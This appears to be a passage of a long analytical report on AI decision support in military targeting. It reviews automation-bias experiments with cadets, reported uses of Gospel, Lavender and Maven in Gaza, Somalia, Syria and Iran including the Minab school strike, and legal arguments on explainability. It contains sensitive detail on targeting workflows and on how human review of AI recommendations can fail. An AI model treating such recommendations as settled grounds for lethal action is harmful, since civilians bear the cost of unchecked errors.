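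In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers chose at random whether this advice was right. They told cadets either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was still being tested and trained. For comparison, they used 702 civilians from a 2022 survey in nine countries that had included the same task. These civilians were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

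In the headline result, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These figures understate how often participants followed bad advice when they received it. They are percentages of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, which is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, so cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled.

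Even the higher figures include only people who changed their answer. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change, so the study doesn't count that cadet as following wrong advice. This kind of agreement is dangerous in targeting because, if an analyst and the software both mistake a crutch for a rifle, each error seems to confirm the other.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials (229 of 516) and civilians in 45.1%. In most of those 229 trials, the cadets had probably already given the right answer, and the advice merely confirmed it. They had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly. Otherwise, if the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, or 258, cadets ignored almost nine out of every ten pieces of good advice, which is hard to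 believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from cadets' confidence in their own first answers. The 44.4% therefore doesn't show how often cadets who were wrong kept their answer despite correct advice, which is what an army would want to know.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain why cadets did better against wrong advice, though they say they can't prove this. A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians got only 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had little reason to stick with their first choice. However, the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, knowledge of AI and trust in AI, and none of those factors had a significant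 effect of its own. That makes skill a less convincing explanation. It also weakens the case for AI education, since cadets who knew more about AI weren't measurably better at resisting its mistakes. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, were volunteers (45% of those invited), and took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more common.

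### A test record instead of an explanation

The West Point cadets saw no explanation of any output, only a sentence about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The sentence about testing barely affected civilians, who changed their answers in 11.7% of cases with a well-tested adviser and 11.4% with one still in testing. Another of the study's tables gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the exact rates.

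This suggests an alternative to explainable AI, telling operators how well the system did in tests and letting them adjust their trust. Cadets did adjust, within a few seconds and without training on heatmaps. A test record can also show how accurate the system is under particular conditions, which no explanation of a single output does. It would help an analyst looking at the dusk street to know that the system was right 55% of the time at dusk, against 90% at noon, while a heatmap would look much the same at either hour.

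But the experiment shows only that cadets believed the sentence describing the adviser as "well tested". The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, regardless of the description, so the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets' trust as better calibrated, but it followed a label unrelated to accuracy. In a real system, the label might be true, or true only under the test conditions. For example, the US Air Force program that failed at a new viewing angle may have performed well in tests at the old one.

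A test record, like a calibrated confidence score, can't show which recommendations are wrong. To judge that, the operator needs information about the individual case, from an explanation or from the sources behind it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best counter automation bias make people engage with an output and verify it independently. The factory workers with a faultless circuit board beside them had this kind of design. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

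### Shooting or holding fire

In the Australian experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, participants decided themselves whether to shoot. In 2024, each of 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, playing a gunner who protects colleagues from a position 500 metres away. In each clip, a person appears and approaches or walks past one of them. The person produces a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The right decision was to shoot anyone with a weapon who showed hostile intent and to spare anyone with a camera or phone.

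Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels were made to look like the output of software such as Athena AI. The team showed clear clips to 54 cadets and found that the labels had no significant effect. The team suspected that people could see too well to need help, so it darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The labels still had no significant effect, although a 2023 pilot study by the same project had suggested that they might.

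The labels made little difference to accuracy. In the clear clips, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with incorrect ones. In the blurred clips, they did best with incorrect labels, at 72.2%, compared with 69.4% with correct ones and 66.7% with none. That ranking is probably noise. Twenty-seven people made 12 decisions each, or about 108 for each kind of label, so the best and worst results are only about six decisions apart.

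The experiment was small enough that labels could have helped or harmed people's decisions a good deal without producing a significant effect. In the model for the clear rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was 0.00 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.21. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to +0.41. For a decision that people would otherwise get right half the time, that interval covers anything from about 40% to 60% correct.

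The object the person held mattered much more. For someone in military clothing with an incorrect label, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if the object was a rifle and 32% if it was a camera. In the blurred clips, the figures were 87% and 20%. In both cases, the typical cadet would shoot the person with the camera more often than not. The team chose an oddly shaped camera because soldiers encounter unfamiliar objects, and it seems to have looked a lot like a weapon.

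Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the cadets were hesitant to fire. They report 96.1% accuracy in the clear clips when the right decision was to hold fire and 68.9% when it was to shoot. Roughly half the clips showed an armed person, so these two figures should average close to the overall accuracy of 77.6%, but they average 82.5%. They fit if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9% is the share of *shots* that were right. This reading also matches the results for the camera. It means that 31% of the shots in the clear clips, and 37% in the blurred clips, hit someone holding a camera or phone. On this reading, the cadets were too quick to fire, even in some clips that showed a correct label.

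So the labels failed where the operator most needed them. A label reading "camera" gives no reason, so a cadet who thinks they see a rifle can't tell whether they or the AI is mistaken. An enlarged still of the object, or a picture of the same model of camera beside it, might have given them something to check. The experiment didn't include anything like that, so it tests identification by AI, not explanation.

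The cadets' impressions of their performance were unreliable. They were overwhelmingly confident that they had decided correctly, including when they hadn't, and were more confident in the blurred clips than in the clear ones. Many also believed the labels had affected them. In the blurred clips, 45.2% of responses about incorrect labels described a negative effect and 22.1% a positive one. The researchers think the cadets who reported a positive effect had misread the scene themselves, so the wrong label seemed to confirm their judgement.

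*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, gives a second account of the same experiments and considers why the cadets ignored the labels. The briefing had told them that labels could be wrong. People also tend to prefer what they see for themselves to information from a tool they don't understand. Many cadets said afterwards that they stopped trusting the AI as soon as they caught its first mistake. That reaction is understandable, but it means ignoring correct labels as well as wrong ones. An explanation that showed which labels to keep trusting after an error would be useful, but the experiments didn't test one.

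### Comparing the three

| | Israel | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,015 military personnel | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | 81 cadets |
| Decision | Approve a simulated strike | Identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy | Shoot or hold fire |
| Source of advice | AI or human analysts | AI or a human analyst | Imitation AI labels |
| Extra information | Source data | How well tested the adviser was | None |
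| Reported outcome | Willingness to approve | Changes to a right or wrong answer | Right and wrong decisions to shoot |

All three experiments count against the idea that military personnel simply obey the machine, but they don't show that automation bias is only a civilian problem, because they made scepticism easy. At West Point, the AI was right about half the time on a question with two answers, so its advice was worthless. The Australian labels were also wrong about as often as they were right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An army would only field a system that seemed accurate, so the worst complacency should appear with systems much better than those in the experiments.

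The stakes were also low. West Point cadets earned 0.1% of their course credit for finishing the survey, and some of the Australians complained that the clips were so slow that they felt no urgency. It isn't obvious whether higher stakes would make people more or less wary of the AI. The Israeli participants became warier as the expected civilian harm rose, which suggests that operators facing a real strike might be warier still. Dobos and colleagues describe an opposite pressure, called moral buffering, in which people defer to a machine partly to share the blame with it, but no one can feel that pressure over an imaginary strike.

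All the participants also decided alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures might call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. The error would then come from the people who wrote the procedures, even if the operator was sceptical. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams, which could test whether an analyst who doubts a flag says so when a commander is waiting.

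Trusting a system too little isn't always safer than trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed. The Australian cadets who shot the person with the camera despite a correct label made a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

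### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies gave military personnel a mix of right and wrong targeting recommendations, with and without explanations, and counted how many wrong ones they refused. The Israeli team added source data but reported approval rates rather than errors. The American and Australian teams counted errors but showed no explanations. None of the studies used heatmaps, counterfactuals or written justifications, so the best figures for those methods still come from studies of circuit boards and chest X-rays.

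The missing experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose researchers want to detect whether an explanation lowers the share of wrong recommendations that people approve from 50% to 40%. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual level of significance, the number of wrong recommendations each group must see is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

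With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, that comes to 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each group has to judge about 3,840 recommendations. A sample the size of the Israeli one, divided into two groups, would need about four decisions per person. The number would be somewhat higher because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, which would be a better test of complacency, each person would need to make about 38 decisions, which would still take no more than an afternoon.

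Preparing suitable recommendations would be harder than recruiting participants. The researchers would need recorded scenes in which later evidence established who was a fighter, and errors made by a real classifier instead of labels swapped by hand. They should also compare several kinds of information, such as a heatmap, a list of sources and an accurate record of the classifier's test results, because an operator with three minutes can't study all of them. They would also need a control group that sees irrelevant extra text, since people may approve more strikes just because there is more text on the screen.

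Kahn and colleagues could measure errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. In targeting, an operator might overlook a child beside an approved target because the software didn't detect the child. An experiment could include such undetected people in its scenes and count how often operators notice them, with and without an explanation that draws attention to someone else.

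The experiments also did not test reviewers. Every participant played someone making or supporting a decision on the spot, rather than a weapons lawyer deciding whether to accept a classifier or an investigator working out why a strike went wrong. Reviewers have more time and different evidence, so the results for operators may not apply to them. An experiment on reviewers could show military lawyers and testers two classifiers, one of which relies on a shortcut such as a damaged wall, and ask which they would reject. Adebayo and colleagues' civilian participants mostly failed a similar test when nobody had warned them what to look for.

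## Evidence from targeting systems used in war

In real wars, unlike in the experiments with soldiers, people have acted on recommendations under pressure and with lives at stake. But the armies involved hold nearly all the records of what their operators saw. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that without privileged access it is difficult to identify software's precise role in a particular attack. They offer their review of systems in Gaza, Ukraine and American operations as a guide to trends, not a definitive description. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and official denials often address only part of what those sources allege.

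### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military acknowledges using Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In a November 2023 statement, it said that Gospel produces a recommendation for an analyst, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. An analyst who accepted every recommendation would also produce a complete match, so a match isn't evidence that the analyst checked anything. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said the machine produced 100 targets per day in the 2021 Gaza war, up from about 50 per year previously. There is no public example of what the analyst sees.

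Lavender, which reportedly scores people, is far more disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an account based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for similar characteristics among the people of Gaza, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a suspected militant, and at one point the list held 37,000 names. They also said another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed person went home, where an attack was likely to kill the family too.

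The officers said a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. After that, the military reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had chosen a person or examining the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it weren't militants. With a sample of 300, the margin of error gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The officers also said that the threshold changed over time. Lowering it adds people with weaker scores, so the error rate found at one threshold may not hold at another. The checkers presumably relied on the same kind of intelligence as the system did, in which case the 90% partly measures how often they agreed with the system rather than how often it was right.

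The military denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Its statement included no error rate or approval time. The denial is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, later reported by The Guardian, in which a senior officer of the intelligence unit 8200 described using machine learning to find unknown members of an armed group based on known ones. However, the officer was discussing operations in 2021 and said that people made the decisions.

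In December 2024, The Washington Post reported, also citing unnamed people, that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some troops skipped even that. If so, the 20-second check was not a uniform procedure, and some operators had to find evidence outside the system. No outsider has seen logs that would show how common either practice was.

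The officers who spoke to +972 named specific causes of error, which makes it possible to ask what an explanation could have exposed.

| Reported cause | What a feature attribution might show | What a dated list of sources might show |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's phone had passed to someone else | The phone counted heavily | When anyone last confirmed who used the phone |
| Two people shared a name | Little, if the mix-up came before scoring | Which records the system had joined together |
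| The training data labelled civil defence workers as operatives | Contact patterns typical of "operatives" | Nothing obviously wrong |

For the phone, an operator would do best with both the attribution and the date. The attribution would show that the case rested on the phone, and the date would show that nobody had checked it for a year. Neither would help much in 20 seconds, because the operator would still have to find out who has the phone now. The third error comes from wrong training labels, so no explanation would expose it to an operator. A reviewer could find it, but only by reading the labels.

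### How well Maven recognises objects

The American record is somewhat fuller. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, that Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting. Palantir then took its place, and its Maven Smart System combined the different feeds on one display. "Maven" can therefore mean the object-recognition models or the larger system that uses them, and published accuracy figures are for the models.

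Military Times reports the best-known accuracy figures for Maven, which come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites lower figures for the first models from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. It reports that their detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10%.

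Those numbers resemble the accuracy losses in the radar experiments on unfamiliar ground, but they don't show which kind of error the software makes, which an operator would most want to know. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the software misses 40 of every 100 tanks. It could also mean that 40 of every 100 things it marks as tanks are something else, which is far more dangerous to civilians whose vehicles are mistaken for tanks. The figures also predate the war with Iran, and nobody has published the accuracy of the models the United States used there.

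### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars analysis, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press.

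The casualties have been public since 2019, but Maven's role became known only in 2026, through Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and it never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was inferring that the vehicle was a threat. A heatmap would have coloured the vehicle, but the commander would have learned nothing from it about the people inside. The most useful display would have listed the only source, an automatic detection a few seconds old, and shown that nothing connected the vehicle to the compound. This would have made clear how little anyone knew, but a commander in the middle of a raid might still have treated an unknown vehicle as a danger, especially one that had appeared without warning.

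### Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha is a single case. To look for a wider effect, Airwars and The Intercept compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there with those in the two years after. They took the arrival date, December 2017, from Manson's reporting, and the strike and casualty figures from Airwars's records. Bot Mutiny reports the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

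| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher rate per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to 31 or more of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

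One would expect more strikes if Maven worked as intended, since the programme aimed to find more targets and speed up attacks. But other things also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes wouldn't harm non-combatants. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

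These causes are hard to separate because of their timing. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some of their effect. Monthly figures might help separate them. A jump in spring 2017 would suggest the rules were the cause, and one in early 2018 would be more consistent with Maven, although the rules could also have taken months to change behaviour.

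Shabibi correctly finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but this comparison could have missed a real benefit. Suppose looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike by 65%, and Maven cut them by 20%. The result would be 0.39 × 1.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51, close to the 0.52 that Airwars recorded. The figure could also be the same if Maven increased deaths and the looser rules had a smaller effect. Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

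A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The company offered no figures, and Palantir's display was not the system that arrived in Somalia in 2017. There is also no public record of what an operator at the Somali base saw beside a detection. The data can't show whether an explanation, or the lack of one, affected any strike.

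### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission examined satellite images, videos and munitions, and interviewed 73 people for its wider report on Iran. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first exploded on the lower floor. The second hit the upper floor after children had gone up there, and killed many of them.

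The death toll remains uncertain. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, while the UN mission reported more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Official Iranian figures aren't always consistent. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes an announcement that gave at least 110 dead schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120.

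The school had once been part of the base, but Amnesty's analysis of satellite images shows that it was walled off at some point between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost of an article on the attack, adds that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Anyone who looked at a recent image would have had reason to doubt that the building was still military.

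The UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and that none had gone astray, but an unnamed American official told The Intercept (2026) that the military had mistaken the school for part of the base. The mission still judged the failure reckless, "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*), because the United States hadn't verified the target thoroughly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

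Unnamed officials have given several accounts of how the mistake went uncorrected for a decade. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of potential targets for the American military. Human Rights Watch (2026) relays a New York Times report that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates using outdated data from the agency. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis written within a month of the strike, also attributes the failure to old target information that nobody verified.

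The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note and the systems involved weren't connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that there had been repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that bypassing them had directly contributed to the strike.

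If the note never reached the planners, they lacked information, whereas commanders who overrode a warning had at least some of that information and went ahead. Both accounts could be true, because the note concerned this site while the warnings may have concerned old records in general. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, also lists haste and cuts to the military's civilian-protection team among the causes. People whose job is to look for schools on a target list can catch this kind of error without understanding any software, but it isn't publicly known whether the staff who were cut would have examined this target.

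### What officials acknowledge about Minab

Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which stops short of accepting responsibility. The Pentagon has not released its review. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, citing three sources, that military assessors finished the first two stages of a damage assessment within a week, and that both pointed to the United States. Months later, leaders still hadn't ordered the third stage, a standard review meant to help explain what had happened.

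AI's role in the strike is the least settled part of the account. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when journalists asked in March whether AI had played a part, the defence secretary's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment.

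| Claim | Evidence for it | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Video, weapons specialists, UN mission | "Correlated" with an American attack |
| Planners used outdated information | Unnamed officials, groups cited by the UN mission | No published finding |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources | No comment during the investigation |
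| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's reporting | Maven doesn't select targets independently |
| A person made the final decision | The opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general | Human commanders decide on all strikes |

The last two claims are compatible. A commander can make the final decision about a site that Maven recommended, just as the operator in the dusk case can approve a flag. The official statement says that Maven doesn't select targets independently, which doesn't rule out a recommendation. Settling the matter would require a record of where the site first entered the plan and what the screen showed when someone approved it.

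### Would a date have exposed the error?

Minab is the strongest public case for showing operators the age and source of the information behind a target rather than an explanation of the model. This argument is sounder than most claims about Minab because it doesn't depend on what Maven did.

If planners took the site from an old list and Maven only displayed it, there was no recommendation to explain. If Maven ranked the site against others, a faithful explanation might have been that naval facilities rank highly. If Maven proposed the site, a feature attribution would probably have pointed to the database entry that called it a naval facility. In all three cases, the operator would have read the same false description, and in the last two, an explanation based on it.

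The entry could have included a date, such as "naval facility, use of building last checked in 2012" (the year is invented). An operator could then have doubted a 14-year-old check and asked for a new image, which would have shown the wall and the play area.

The reported warnings are the best evidence against this argument. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had a system that warned of old intelligence, much as a dated display might, and people bypassed it. They might have ignored a more prominent date too. The experiments with soldiers can't settle this, because none of them tested whether people act on a warning about old information when a war is starting and commanders want targets.

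Flagging old records can also produce too many warnings. Suppose 400 of 1,000 planned targets rest on records more than five years old, and one of the 400 is now a school. Every warning is right about the record's age, but the other 399 buildings are still what their records describe, and people soon learn to click past the warning. Comparing a new image with the old one might take ten minutes per target, or about 67 hours for all 400. Eight analysts could finish in just over eight hours. That is feasible for a planned opening attack, but not for targets that appear an hour before the strike.

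A target record may show a recent date because someone corrected the coordinates or changed the format, without checking the building's use. A display that showed only "last updated" could then make an old judgement look recent, so it would need to show when a person last confirmed that use. The display would also have missed the analyst's note if that note was in a system with no link to the target record.

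If Maven combined the database entry with recent imagery, an attribution could still have shown the operator something the date alone wouldn't reveal, such as that the imagery had hardly affected the recommendation. But the useful next step would still have been to look at the building.

A source marked with its date would still have given operators a better chance of noticing the error than an explanation of the model, but probably not a reliable one. A rule that kept an old target off the strike list until someone had looked at a recent image would have been a stronger safeguard. Commanders can override rules too, but an override leaves a record of who made it and when, which investigators can find.

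### Central Command adds more AI checks

Central Command's response went partly in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

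An alert such as "database: naval facility; recent images: playground" would meet the factory experiment's standard for a good explanation, because the analyst can check the images to see whether the alert is right. It might also have flagged the school, but there are no published tests of how many civilian buildings the checks find or how often they raise false alarms.

The checks create a new source of error, since analysts may treat a target without an alert as verified. That would be dangerous if the software had only the old record, because it would have nothing to check that record against. An analyst therefore needs to know what the software compared. "No inconsistency found in three images from this month" is more useful than "No inconsistency found", which could mean that there was nothing to compare.

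Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases by itself. This restriction is sensible, since software that could rewrite a database might also relabel a real school as a naval facility. But if nobody corrects an entry after an alert, the same error can return in the next plan or in a system without the new checks. The remedy for the kind of failure at Minab therefore still depends on people having the time and authority to fix a record.

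In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) propose that lawmakers ask defence officials how they use AI for targeting and what protections they have against civilian harm. A useful answer about the new checks would include how many planned targets the checks flagged, how many of those turned out to be civilian, and how many strikes went ahead despite an alert.

### Secrecy and second-hand evidence

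Many of the sources on Minab repeat one another. Human Rights Watch relied on The New York Times for its account of the outdated data, The New Arab relied on CNN for the bypassed warnings, and The Decoder relied on the Los Angeles Times for the missed note. The original reports may also rely on some of the same unnamed officials. A reader who counts each article as separate evidence can make the same mistake as an operator who treats two intelligence reports from one informant as independent confirmation.

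The early history of Maven depends heavily on one journalist's reporting. Manson wrote both the 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven's accuracy and the book that gives its arrival date in Somalia and its role at Barisha. These findings don't confirm each other as three separate investigations would, though her reporting may well be right in every detail.

Details also change as outlets repeat them. Iran's figure of 168 dead included teachers and parents, but Dnevni avaz printed it as 168 dead pupils. That error is easy to correct because the original figure is public, but a similar change to an unnamed official's description of what Maven did would be almost impossible to detect.

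Sources have interests, too. An intelligence officer may prefer to blame a commander's haste, a commander may prefer to blame the database, and a supplier has an incentive to stress that a person made the decision. Their statements may still be true, but the public hears from people who want to talk, about the parts of the process they want to discuss.

The cases that reach the press are also unusual. Journalists and the UN investigated Minab because so many children died there. Databases may never record a wrongly identified guard at a rural crossroads, or a strike that an analyst cancelled after noticing an old date. Without those cases, no one can calculate how often Maven or Lavender is wrong, how often people catch the errors, or whether explanations help them do so. An army could count some of the strikes its analysts cancelled, but it would have an incentive to publish only the successes.

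Armies have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how a system recognises a launcher. But secrecy also covers facts that would be of little use to an enemy. The Pentagon could publish the date on the Minab record, whether Maven recommended the site, which warnings appeared, and who could override them, without revealing how any model works. These facts would show whether the operators lacked the information or had it and went ahead anyway.

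## What the law requires people to know, and what reviewers can check

It also matters legally whether the people behind an attack lacked information or had it and went ahead. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, including anything the commander could feasibly have found out, not by what emerged later. No treaty on the conduct of war mentions explainable AI, so whether the treaties require it depends on how much a person has to know before ordering an attack.

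### Reasons a commander can give

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that existing rules depend on explanations. A police officer has to state the grounds for an arrest, and a judge has to give reasons for a ruling. The law of war is more abstract than most domestic law, so the legality of an attack often depends on whether the commander's explanation withstands scrutiny. A commander who can't find out why the software flagged someone can give little explanation for attacking that person.

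Sullivan applies this to each of the main rules. On distinction, the hard cases are civilians who may be taking a direct part in hostilities. An American naval handbook does not define direct participation and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from the relevant facts available. Sullivan doubts that anyone can do this with facts they don't know. On proportionality, Canada expects commanders to hold an honest and reasonable expectation that the attack will contribute something, and Germany says that abstract calculations of military advantage are impossible. If software weighs the advantage against the civilian harm and displays only a recommendation, the commander has lost control of that judgement. On precautions, it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information made the person a target and how much weight it had.

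In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That wording concerns effects, such as whom the weapon would hit in a crowded street, more than the calculation behind one output. A good general account of those effects, based on testing, might therefore be enough.

Sullivan is right that a commander needs reasons, but those reasons don't have to include an explanation of the software. Commanders already rely on sources they can't fully examine, such as informants with unknown motives. "The software flagged him, it has been right nine times out of ten in this district, and the drone video shows him loading a mortar" gives a reason to attack without explaining how the network works. The flag alone isn't a reason to attack, and adding a heatmap over the long object in the dusk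 case would barely help. The accuracy figure also has to be real. West Point cadets trusted an adviser more when researchers called it well tested, although it was no more accurate.

The argument is strongest on proportionality, because a single score that combines harm and advantage hides a judgement the law leaves to people. The simplest remedy is for software to estimate how many people are in the building and for the commander to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

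If the system gave "carrying rifle" as the reason for a score that was actually based on the wall, the commander could still use that false explanation to give a good account of the decision. A lawyer might then find that the commander acted reasonably, even though the person killed had a crutch and not a rifle.

### Predictability and practice

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that the demand for explanations is largely aimed at the wrong people, because the soldiers who use a weapon mainly need to predict what it will do. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI. A soldier who knows when such a missile works and when it doesn't can use it lawfully without being an engineer. Even an opaque system may be acceptable where targeting mistakes are unlikely, as when software flies a fighter jet in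 a dogfight.

Wood doubts, for several reasons, that explanations would help users of more complex systems. When a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation. Nobody can prepare a useful one beforehand either, because the angle, light and temperature at which the weapon will encounter each target are unknown. A list of every factor that might matter would be too long, and a short list might omit the one that did matter.

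With supervised systems, the problem is instead that the explanation may mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which nearly identical heatmaps were given as explanations for labeling the same photograph of a dog as a Siberian husky and as a transverse flute. Anyone who saw only a map like the one for the husky would have found it reassuring.

He also worries that explanations may lead an army to decide that anyone trained on one explainable system can run another, or that such a system doesn't need a dedicated, experienced operator. Explainability then becomes a "check box" that makes a system look fit for use.

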